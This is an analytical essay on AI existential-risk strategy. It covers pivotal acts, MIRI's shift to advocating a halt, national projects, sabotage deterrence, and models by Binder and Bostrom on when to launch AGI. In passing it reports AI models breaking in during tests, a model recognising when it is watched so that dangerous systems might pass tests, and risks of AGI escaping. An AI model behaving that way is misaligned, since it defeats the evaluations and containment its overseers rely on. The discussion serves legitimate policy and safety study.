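The plan needs an AI that is strong enough to stop every rival but weak enough for its builders to control. Yudkowsky argues that no harmless AI could perform a pivotal act, which suggests that such a system may not exist. Barnett and Scher point out that even a superintelligence might be unable to stop a nuclear power from retaliating after a first strike. They add that the actions needed to make the world safe might be physically impossible or too invasive for any government to accept.

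However, the power needed depends on how much resistance the project meets. Destroying every GPU against the wishes of governments and companies would take enormous power. Governments that had already agreed to stop might only need help checking each other's data centres. An AI that designs better monitoring equipment for them could be far weaker than one that has to defeat an army.

Barnett and Scher suggest that a project could aim for a specific strategic capability, which might be safer than building a superintelligence and then looking for a use for it. For example, AI workers no more capable than the people they replace could give their owner a large economic advantage without further advancing AI capabilities. The project could also demonstrate what its system can do, promise to share the benefits, or convince rivals that misalignment threatens them too.

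These gentler methods make the dilemma less severe, but most of them are slow. A company or country needs years to turn an economic advantage into political influence, which is too long for a project that is only three months ahead. A weak but safe AGI is therefore most useful when the main governments already want to end the acute risk period, in which case the project has less need to act alone.

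### The lead might be too short

In 2026, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead in AI and that any lead was only a few months. This agrees with Epoch AI's scores from May, in which the three leading closed developers were too close to rank with confidence.

Bostrom is fairly favourable to a front-runner using its lead to pause and take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. The competitor might even agree to stop as well if the case for caution were clear enough. But a developer with a three-month lead can gain at most three months this way.

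In 2017, Yudkowsky thought an adequate project would need a much longer lead, of about two years. He expected the project to spend at least one year with an AGI that it couldn't yet use safely, but that a thief could make capable of destroying the world by removing its safeguards. If the project had only a three-month lead, that lead would run out at least nine months before it could start its pivotal act.

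Theft could also end the lead suddenly. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the current path, companies will build advanced AI before they can protect their models from hostile states. They say algorithmic secrets are poorly protected too and spread easily across borders.

MIRI's other conditions for an adequate project don't look much closer to being met in late 2026. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests count against both companies' security, and developers still don't understand their models nearly as well as MIRI wanted. Open models match closed ones within four to ten months, which suggests that important methods soon leak or that other researchers soon rediscover them.

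On the public evidence, no project meets all the conditions. The leading companies clearly lack the lead and the understanding that MIRI asked for. They do better on putting alignment first, since both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted valuable training for safety reasons. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company's leaders are trustworthy. A secret project might meet all the conditions, but outsiders would have no reason to believe it did.

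Someone who expects alignment to be much easier than MIRI does could accept a lower standard. If the final safety work takes only a month, a three-month lead may be enough. So the short leads of 2026 rule out the plan under MIRI's assumptions about alignment, but not under every reasonable set.

### Rivals might find out

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to laboratories even intending to carry out a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he criticises the view that the only or best way to reduce existential risk is for a team with an aligned AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. He thinks the arguments for this view are flawed and that the view harms institutions that adopt it. He was relieved that successful AI laboratories didn't seem to hold it.

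An invented example shows how the intention to use AGI to end the acute risk period could make a race worse. Suppose a rival values coming first at 100 points, coming second at 50 and a catastrophe at zero. If it works carefully, it has a 50% chance of winning and causes no catastrophe, for an average of 75 points. If it cuts corners, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it avoids one, a 70% chance of winning. That averages 68 points, so the rival works carefully.

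If the rival learns that the winner will shut everyone else down, coming second becomes worth nothing. Careful work is then worth 50 points and cutting corners is worth 56, so the rival cuts corners, and the careful project has made the world more dangerous before building anything.

Governments could react more violently than companies. Barnett and Scher warn that a national AGI project might push China to join a race or sabotage American AI development. They also imagine Russia threatening nuclear war to stop an intelligence explosion.

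Defenders of pivotal acts can answer that the race exists anyway, and that rivals would fear any laboratory with an AGI, whatever it promised. This is partly right, because a government can't safely assume that a company will never use its power. But a stated plan to shut rivals down would remove any doubt that the laboratory intends to use that power, and hiding the plan would make the laboratory harder to trust later. The laboratory could reduce the fear by promising rivals a share of the benefits and a say in what happens next, if it could make the promise believable.

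In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could change the world's course together through many separate acts. He accepts that this takes more coordination than a single act, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. Rivals would have less reason to fear a process they were part of. The drawback is that this would be slow, since large groups of institutions rarely agree on anything within a few months.

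### Nobody could check the winner's power

If the plan worked, the project would control the world's only AGI and could stop anyone from building another. Yudkowsky expected in 2017 that the first task-directed AGI would be unable to defend itself against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent or closely supervise every other advanced system. Anyone who wanted to use AGI to make people more intelligent, for example, would need the operators' permission.

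The operators might start with good intentions and later refuse to give up their position. If their rule became a permanent tyranny, the plan would have failed even though it had prevented extinction. Barnett and Scher note that a government might instead build a superintelligence and then not use it, because everyone feared that somebody would abuse it.

One defence of the plan is that the operators could limit themselves to preventing dangerous AGI, which would give humanity the option of waiting. A project that immediately told an AI to create the best possible future would be making a much larger decision on everyone's behalf. This is a good reason to prefer a limited plan, but it doesn't make the operators accountable to anyone.

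Dividing control among several institutions would help. Outsiders could have a veto over using the AGI without violating MIRI's condition that leaders without technical expertise mustn't be able to prevent the technical leaders from deleting the code, because that condition protects only the power to stop. But the outsiders would need time to understand what they were approving, and if that took two months, it would use up most of a three-month lead. Telling more people about the plan in advance would also increase the chance that a rival would hear of it.

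### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In the second, the United States races to build superintelligence and control it alone. In the third, governments leave private companies mostly free, as they largely did in 2025. In the fourth, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening sabotage. The table gives Barnett and Scher's rating of each risk.

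| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of people who favour the halt, and they follow mainly from how each scenario is described. They also give little indication of how likely each scenario is. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation separately, as a disadvantage of the halt. The low risks in the first row apply to a halt that countries have managed to set up, so they don't include the risk that remains after a failed attempt.

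### A national project

A national project is the closest of the four scenarios to the pivotal-act plan. The US government would try to keep powerful AI away from rivals while using AI to speed up its own AI research. If the resulting AI were aligned, the government could use it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country and shut down competing projects. Barnett and Scher base this scenario on writing by Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

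Such a project could solve some of the problems that a company can't. It could merge American laboratories that were a few weeks apart into one team, whose lead would then depend on how far behind other countries were. The AI Futures Project estimated that other countries would take about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. A government could also provide much better security. Money needn't be the limit, since the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American economic output in their most expensive years.

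Barnett and Scher describe seven ways the project could fail:

1. Another country overtakes it.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The race leads to war.
4. AI progress runs out of hardware or stops responding to more research.
5. The system is misaligned.
6. The system gives no decisive advantage.
7. The government abuses its power, or can't take the necessary action.

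Even if the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each of these failures, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of avoiding them all. A plan with so many necessary steps therefore needs each one to be very likely to succeed. The calculation isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because some of the failures wouldn't cause one and the real chances wouldn't be independent.

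A national project would probably worsen the problems of provocation and unchecked power, because other countries would see it as a weapons programme. Barnett and Scher oppose such a project, but they think one that recognised the danger could work on enforcing a halt instead. The halt would be easier because only a few developers would have to stop.

### Stronger defences

Some people hope that no one will need to stop all AGI projects, because many companies and governments will use AI to strengthen their defences. The programmer Vitalik Buterin calls this defensive acceleration. Developers would speed up work on technologies that protect people, such as computer security and faster detection of new diseases, so that a careless or hostile project could do less damage. This is the clearest alternative to a pivotal act, because nobody would need a decisive advantage over everyone else.

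Barnett and Scher doubt it would be enough. They expect some technologies, particularly biological weapons, to be much easier to use for attack than to defend against. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter a terrorist who was willing to die, so defenders would have to block each kind of attack directly.

Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a catastrophe and defences stop each attempt with 99% probability. At least one attempt then succeeds in about 10% of years, and the risk reaches 63% over ten years. Defences can end the acute risk period only if they become nearly perfect or far fewer people can try.

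Controls on supplies could reduce the number of attempts. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what customers are buying. Barnett and Scher think this could reduce some biological risks at little cost. Such controls need more government involvement than light regulation does, but far less than a worldwide halt.

Strong defences also don't guarantee that power stays spread out. Supporters of having many AI developers think this makes a takeover by one of them less likely. Barnett and Scher think the overall effect is unclear, because AI could still make a few companies extremely rich, and someone seeking power could use threats and extortion even among many competitors.

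Defensive work is useful under any plan and doesn't have to wait for AGI. But it gives little reason to build AGI sooner if attackers get the same system a few months later.

### Threats of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a kind of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". As Barnett and Scher explain it, each great power threatens to interfere with any rival AI project it considers dangerous. The interference might begin with cyberattacks or corrupted training data and, in an extreme case, extend to bombing a data centre. If the threats are believable, every country keeps its AI below the dangerous level, and no country has to carry out its threat.

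There are precedents for the sabotage itself. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malicious software, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War. Deterrence, though, depends on timing. If a rival needs *D* months to detect a forbidden project and *S* months to sabotage it, and the project needs *B* months to gain a decisive advantage, then the threat works only when

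*D* + *S* < *B*

Suppose a rival needs two months to detect an AGI project and one month to sabotage it, while the project needs six months to gain an advantage. The rival then has three months to spare. If better algorithms or more chips cut the project's six months to three, the rival has no time to spare.

Large training runs are fairly easy to see and interrupt because they need thousands of advanced chips. But deterrence would be much weaker if a country could gain dangerous abilities by training an existing model a little more. Each side would learn from earlier attacks and fix the weaknesses those attacks had exploited. Deterrence would also require security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies.

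Countries could make the arrangement more stable by allowing inspections, or by dismantling data centres so that a forbidden project would take longer. The more of these steps they took, the more the arrangement would look like an agreed halt. Even then, fear of rivals wouldn't prevent every catastrophe. Barnett and Scher point out that countries reassured about each other's military aims might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and fail to align it.

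Anyone who hopes to end the acute risk period with an AGI also has to consider sabotage. Foreign governments that can see a project getting close may attack it before it can act. If they can't see its progress, they have to guess how close it is, and may attack too early or speed up their own work.

### An off switch, then a halt

Barnett and Scher favour an internationally verified halt, but they first ask governments only to build an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide if they ever decide to. People who disagree about misalignment could still support an off switch, because the controls would also help against terrorists and unauthorised use.

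An off switch has several preconditions. Governments have to know where the chips are and be able to check how they are used. They have to prevent dangerous models from spreading too widely to recall. They also have to decide when to stop, since a false alarm would be expensive and a decision made too late would be useless. According to Barnett and Scher, the hardest part is persuading the people in power that they need an off switch.

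The size of the United States' lead over China also affects how a halt could work. With a large lead, the United States could stop first and use the time to negotiate, and giving up part of its lead would show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead were small, it would have to stop at the same time as China. For that case, Bostrom suggests a limited halt in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

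A few international agreements have restricted dangerous technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These are encouraging but imperfect precedents, as Barnett and Scher acknowledge. AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before countries have to stop developing it, so they would be giving up much more.

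A halt also concentrates some power, though less than a pivotal act by one project would. Barnett and Scher want many countries to enforce the same rules on everyone, including themselves. Bostrom shares Belrose's worry that enforcing a global ban could lead to a world tyranny. He adds that a tightly enforced ban could become permanent, because AI development could not continue in any country.

A halt would keep the acute risk low only while it lasted, and Barnett and Scher think it might have to last decades. During the halt, they suggest, a single international project similar to the physics laboratory CERN might develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. They would lift the halt only when people had good reason to be confident that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe. If the agreement collapsed before anyone knew how to align AGI, the acute risk period would resume, possibly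 with more chips available than before.

### How MIRI changed its mind

MIRI now wants frontier AI development shut down worldwide. In 2017 it expected an aligned AGI to end the acute risk period and was doing research to make that possible. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that it wants to persuade the major powers to carry out the shutdown, and that nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. As a smaller first step, it asks governments and laboratories to install an off switch.

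MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected. They had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than they had thought possible. They still considered an effective agreement unlikely, but less unlikely than a technical solution.

MIRI has kept much of its 2017 argument despite this change. It still thinks the present danger has to end before humanity can safely decide on its long-term future, and that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. It now expects governments to provide the time that an AGI was supposed to provide. Some of its leaders would like people to use that time to increase human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

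MIRI's new position is therefore evidence against one premise of the acute-risk argument, that a careful project could align its system in the time available. People who had worked on this plan for years and had good reasons to want it to succeed concluded that it was failing, which weakens the 2017 text as a reason to hurry. But MIRI's researchers could be wrong about alignment now, as they could have been in 2017, and their failure with particular lines of research doesn't show that other approaches will fail. Their change of mind also isn't evidence that a halt is feasible.

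A critic who replied to MIRI's strategy thought it greatly exaggerated the danger. The critic put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% without a global pause. The critic also complained that MIRI's theory yielded no new predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another reader answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing next month's weather. A third replied that scientists also predict the climate of 2040, so a good theory should yield some predictions about the years before the disaster.

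The critic's complaint about the lack of testable predictions is fair, and MIRI is far more certain than the evidence justifies. But even a 10% chance of extinction would be a strong reason to look for a safer way to get through the acute risk period. A lower estimate of the danger mainly weakens the case for drastic measures, including both a pivotal act and a halt.

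## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of the transition

If people want the benefits of AGI, they will have to end any halt eventually, and somebody will have to choose when. A careful project with a short lead faces the same choice on a scale of months. Several researchers have built small mathematical models of the benefits and risks of waiting. Nobody knows the right inputs, so we can't use the models to pick a date, but they are useful for finding out which inputs matter.

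### A model with three numbers

In 2021, Binder published a model that Bostrom describes as minimalist. In it, people can build an AGI whenever they choose. If the AGI is aligned, humanity is safe from then on, and if it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until the AGI is built, other dangers carry a yearly chance *h* of extinction. The chance that the AGI is misaligned starts at *p*₀ and falls at a yearly rate *r* as safety research advances. The only aim is human survival.

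Humanity gets through *T* years of waiting with probability *e*^(−*hT*), and the AGI is then aligned with probability 1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rT*). The overall chance of survival is the product of the two:

*e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rT*))

To find the best date, let *p* be the transition risk that remains at some moment. Waiting a little longer reduces that risk at the rate *rp*. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *h*, but this costs something only in the cases where the AGI would have been aligned, so the cost is *h*(1 − *p*). People should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal when

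*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

Suppose waiting carries a constant risk of catastrophe, *h* per year, while the risk from the transition to AGI starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially at rate *r* per year. People should stop waiting when the transition risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *p*₀ is higher than this, the best wait is (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*] years. If *p*₀ is lower, they should build the AGI immediately.

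Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls by roughly a tenth each year (*r* = 0.1). If the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should wait 30 years, until the transition risk is about 1%, which gives humanity a 96% chance of survival. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should wait about eight years, until the transition risk is 9%, and the chance of survival is 84%. Building AGI immediately would give an 80% chance in both cases. If the background risk is 2.5% a year or more, waiting isn't worthwhile.

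Missing the best date by a few years barely lowers the chance of survival. With a background risk of 1%, waiting four years gives an 83% chance and waiting 15 years gives 82%. Misjudging the background risk can be much worse. Someone who thinks it is 0.1% when it is really 1% will wait 30 years and reduce the chance of survival to 73%, lower than if they had built the AGI at once. The opposite mistake lowers the chance of survival by about six percentage points.

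Oddly, the model also implies that very slow safety research is a reason to hurry. If *h* is 1% and *r* is only 0.02, people should accept a transition risk of up to 33%, because waiting wouldn't reduce it fast enough. But this result assumes that safety research lowers the risk steadily. If Soares is right that much alignment research is serial, the risk might stay at 20% for two decades and then fall to 1% when the last step is finished. Even with a background risk of 1%, waiting those 20 years would give an 81% chance of survival, slightly better than the 80% chance from building AGI at once.

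### How large the background risk is

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the easiest to estimate, because humans have survived them for about 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000, or about 0.001%.

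Engineered pandemics and nuclear war have no comparable record, so estimates of their danger are personal judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Excluding the risk he attributed to AI leaves about 7% or 8%, or roughly 0.08% a year. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports lower figures from a forecasting tournament. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 1%. Without AI, these estimates are very roughly 0.04% and 0.01% a year.

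The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, and nobody can check them against past extinctions. They also cover slightly different outcomes, since Ord included catastrophes that leave survivors. But all are far below 1% a year. With *p*₀ at 20% and *r* at 0.1, they imply waits of 30 to 55 years. Someone who wants to hurry because of pandemics and nuclear war therefore has to believe that these dangers are much greater than most forecasters think, or that new weapons will soon make them so.

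In the acute-risk argument, *h* is much larger because it includes the risk from other people's AGI projects. If a careful project has five rivals, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, its *h* is about 10%. By Binder's rule, it should launch its AGI at any transition risk below 50%. If humanity could stop all six projects and face a background risk of 0.1% a year, it should accept a transition risk of only about 1%.

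Each of the six could reason the same way about the other five. If they all launched systems that each had close to a 50% chance of disaster, they would create a far greater danger than the one they were trying to escape. The rule also assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger, so it doesn't apply to a project that would only sell access to its AGI.

A similar conflict arises when a government cares mainly about its own survival. If it faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it should accept a transition risk of up to 9%, much more than humanity should. Binder pointed out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase existential risk. If the technique reduced the transition risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch AGI, even though waiting would be better for humanity.

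### Adding the growth of hardware

Binder's model doesn't include the overhang argument. One way to add it is to suppose that growing hardware raises the transition risk at a yearly rate *k* while research lowers it at the rate *r*. The risk then falls at the rate *r* − *k*, which replaces *r* in the formulas.

With *k* at 0.05, *r* at 0.1 and a background risk of 1%, the best wait shrinks from about eight years to 3.6, and waiting that long raises the chance of survival only from 80% to 80.4%. Once *k* reaches 0.06, the best choice is to build AGI immediately. If *k* stays at least as large as *r*, waiting never helps, whatever the background risk, because the transition never gets safer.

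With a background risk of 0.1%, however, the same growth in hardware lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 46. Safety research reduces the danger more slowly, but waiting is safe enough to let the research continue. So the overhang argument favors hurrying only if the background risk is fairly high or hardware growth almost cancels the progress in safety.

Nobody has measured *k*. If the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a *k* of 0.05 means each doubling of hardware raises the transition risk by about 4%. If growth slowed to 30% a year, as it could if AI investment levelled off, the same 4% per doubling would give a *k* of about 0.014.

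A temporary burst of hardware growth can make waiting look worse than it is. Suppose *k* is 0.1 for three years and zero afterwards, with *r* still at 0.1 and the background risk at 1%. Waiting doesn't lower the transition risk during the first three years. But waiting another eight years gives an 81.5% chance of survival, compared with 80% for building AGI at once.

Slowing the growth of hardware would help more than hurrying. In the example with *k* at 0.05 and a background risk of 1%, launching on the best date rather than at once adds about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. Stopping hardware from adding to the danger would add another 3.7 percentage points. That favours Sandberg's idea of slowing Moore's law over his idea of finding the software sooner, if either is feasible.

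### Counting the lives of people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 model has the same structure, but it maximises the remaining life-years of people already alive. His 97% threshold came from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and it assumes that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If superintelligence raised it only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

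When people can also choose to launch later, two yearly death rates matter. Before superintelligence the rate is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, and after a successful launch it is *m*₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If safety research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and Bostrom gives the best delay as

(1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. The eight-month delay is barely worthwhile, since it adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years.

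With a background risk of 0.1% and the same rate of safety progress, Binder's rule would set the launch threshold at a transition risk of about 1%. Bostrom's threshold is about twenty times as high because he counts ordinary deaths from age and disease as a harm of waiting. Those deaths are terrible, but they don't make human extinction more likely.

Bostrom also tries other assumptions about what people value. The table gives the best delay when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

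| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after AGI is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

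Discounting later years makes the centuries after a successful AGI launch count for less, so people have less reason to hurry. A higher quality of life after AGI has the opposite effect.

The speed of safety research affects the best delay more than most of these choices do. If the risk starts at 50% and all years count equally, the best delay is about four years when research removes half of the risk each year, and zero when it removes only 1%, as in Binder's model. The best delay is longest at rates in between, when the initial risk is high. For 1% progress and 95% initial risk, Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31, so the table entry appears to be an error.

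Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average. By the same formula, with 10% progress and an initial risk of 50%, someone who expects to live eight more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects 60 should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. The view that life beyond about seventy adds little value would favour a later date, but he rejects it for a world where people could stay young.

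### Time to work on a finished AGI

In a more detailed version, Bostrom adds a "safety windfall", a period of faster safety progress once an AGI exists but its developers haven't yet deployed it widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. When AGI arrives, the yearly rate rises to 70% for 0.3 years, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. At these invented rates, research cuts the risk by almost half in the first 16 months after AGI arrives.

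If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 16 months, which lowers the risk at launch to about 20%. In other scenarios, the best pause ranges from zero to a little over six years. It is usually short because most of the safety gains come early.

Bostrom then supposes that people can also choose when AGI arrives. He concludes that, in the same scenario, they should build it at once and still pause for 16 months. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is the part of his paper most favourable to building AGI sooner.

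However, the faster plan has a higher risk of catastrophe. Using Bostrom's rates, the risk at launch is about 26% rather than 20%, because safety researchers lose the five years before AGI. In return, superintelligence arrives five years earlier, and at the death rate he uses, about 12% of people alive today would otherwise have died in those years. That may be a reasonable trade for someone who counts only the lives of people alive today, but it doesn't reduce existential risk.

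If the launch date stayed the same, moving AGI forward would not change the risk in this scenario. Research removes 5% of the risk each year both before AGI and after the windfall, so people would only collect the windfall earlier. Reaching AGI sooner helps when something forces an early launch. Suppose a careful project must launch in five years because a rival will be ready then. The risk is 39% if its AGI arrives at the last moment, but 22% if it arrives after 3.7 years, because the project then has time to collect the windfall.

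So the windfall supports the acute-risk argument for a project with a fixed deadline, provided that going faster doesn't also speed up its rival and that the project can keep an undeployed AGI from escaping or being stolen. Bostrom mentions that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people develop bioweapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

Another version lets developers test the system during the pause. At first, they consider seven risk levels between 1% and 99% equally likely. Each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Repeated passes justify an earlier launch, and repeated failures a later one. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

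Launching when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a fixed date, is a sensible policy. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. GPT-6 Astra could recognise that it was being watched, which suggests that the most dangerous systems might pass.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost everything the model leaves out. He finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future, now counts only people alive today. He also complains that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

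He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to avoid responsibility. If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other. An old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may prefer an earlier one for the old person's sake, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This doesn't answer Häggström's concern for people not yet born, whom Bostrom's calculation excludes.

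Replying to forum readers with similar complaints, he said he wouldn't endorse the view as a complete guide, but that it could be part of a better one. He pointed out that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. He had also written several papers from the opposite standpoint, and thought it useful to work out what each view implies.

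That is a good defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of ending with a slogan about how fast the world should go, even with the paper's caveat that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Most people care a great deal about their own families and at least somewhat about whether humanity outlives them, so neither Bostrom's model nor Binder's describes them well.

In a rough combination of the two models, the highest acceptable risk falls quickly as humanity's future counts for more. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% and an *r* of 0.1, it falls from about 20% to 12% if humanity's future counts as much as the whole benefit to people now alive, and to about 3% if it counts ten times as much.

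Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also represent the share of the population that would die. The model therefore treats a 26% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 26% of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill a quarter of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, and a 26% chance of extinction seems even worse because it could also prevent all future generations.

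Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people differs morally from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes. He added that the 97% threshold shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he didn't mean it as an acceptable level of risk. These points are fair, but they are also reasons why we can't decide when to launch from life expectancy alone.

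Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to save the people who are dying. Bostrom agreed that better medicine against ageing would justify waiting longer. In the five-year scenario with a 50% initial risk, he found that the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to the level he expects after superintelligence. The case for hurrying to save lives is therefore weaker if ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by less capable AI, could save many of the same people.

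### Growing faster through a dangerous period

Economists have a separate argument that speed can reduce risk. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggests that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", when it has technology that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend a larger share of their resources on safety. The yearly risk first rises with growth and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

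Faster growth makes the early years more dangerous, but the safer period arrives sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that this trade-off may be worthwhile because people spend fewer years in danger overall.

Suppose the yearly risk is 1% today and halves every 20 years as society gets richer. The total risk over all future time is then about 25%. If growth were twice as fast and the risk halved every ten years, the total would be about 13%. But if the faster growth also doubled the yearly risk, the total would still be about 25%. Faster growth therefore reduces state risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk that comes with each new invention, because people would take the same risks in less time.

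In their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider acceleration that doesn't favor any sector, so that safety technology advances along with everything else. They conclude that it reduces the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because society spends less time at each level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to want more safety.

They state the result more cautiously in the abstract of their December 2025 revision, where the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. This is a good argument against assuming that stagnation is safe when dangerous technologies already exist. It doesn't imply that every acceleration is good, because an economy might already be growing faster than the safest rate.

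*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the yearly risk in the revised model as

*m* = *m̃C*^ε*x*^β

Here *C* is consumption, 1 − *x* is the share of output that society gives up to reduce risk, *m̃* sets the overall level of danger, and ε and β measure how strongly consumption and restraint affect it. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the yearly risk, and society would have to reduce *x* by about 29% to keep the risk constant. The whole argument depends on people being willing and able to make such reductions.

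Competing countries may not be able to put their greater wealth toward safety. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of the model, one reader objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If rivalry causes most of the risk, greater wealth could fund weapons as easily as safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* also names a lack of coordination as something that could keep the risk from falling.

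The growth models give little direct support to building AGI sooner. Speeding up AGI alone doesn't speed up every sector equally, because safety research may not keep pace. Much of the danger from AGI is transition risk, which faster growth doesn't reduce. People also have to remain in charge to spend their new wealth on safety, and a misaligned AGI would take that choice away from them.

AGI might help indirectly if a limited, safe version made the world richer and people used the wealth to reduce other dangers. But this assumes somebody has already worked out how to make it safe.

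### The inputs that change the answer

The next table shows Binder's model with one input changed at a time. The first row has a transition risk of 20%, safety progress of *r* = 0.1 and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Change from the first row | Best wait | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 96% |
| Background risk of 0.01% a year | 53 years | 99% |
| Background risk of 1% a year | 8 years | 84% |
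| Background risk of 10% a year, because of rivals | No wait | 80% |
| Transition risk starts at 5% | 16 years | 97% |
| Transition risk starts at 80% | 44 years | 95% |
| Slow safety progress (*r* = 0.02) | 72 years | 89% |
| Fast safety progress (*r* = 0.5) | 9 years | 99% |
| Hardware adds to the danger (*k* = 0.05) | 46 years | 94% |

The initial transition risk, which people argue about most, has little effect on survival here. Raising it from 5% to 80% lowers the chance of survival by only about two or three percentage points, because people can wait until the risk has fallen. Survival therefore depends much more on whether research is reducing the risk than on how high the risk is today.

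This is true only if everyone can wait. If rivals force an immediate launch, humanity's chance of survival is 95% when the transition risk is 5% and 20% when it is 80%. Governments' ability to restrain rivals affects the answer more than any plausible error in estimates of the risk from pandemics or nuclear war. If governments can restrain rivals, the background risk is probably 0.1% a year or less, and waiting for decades is better in the model as long as safety research keeps making progress. If they can't, a careful project may be right to launch an AGI even though humanity as a whole should have waited longer.
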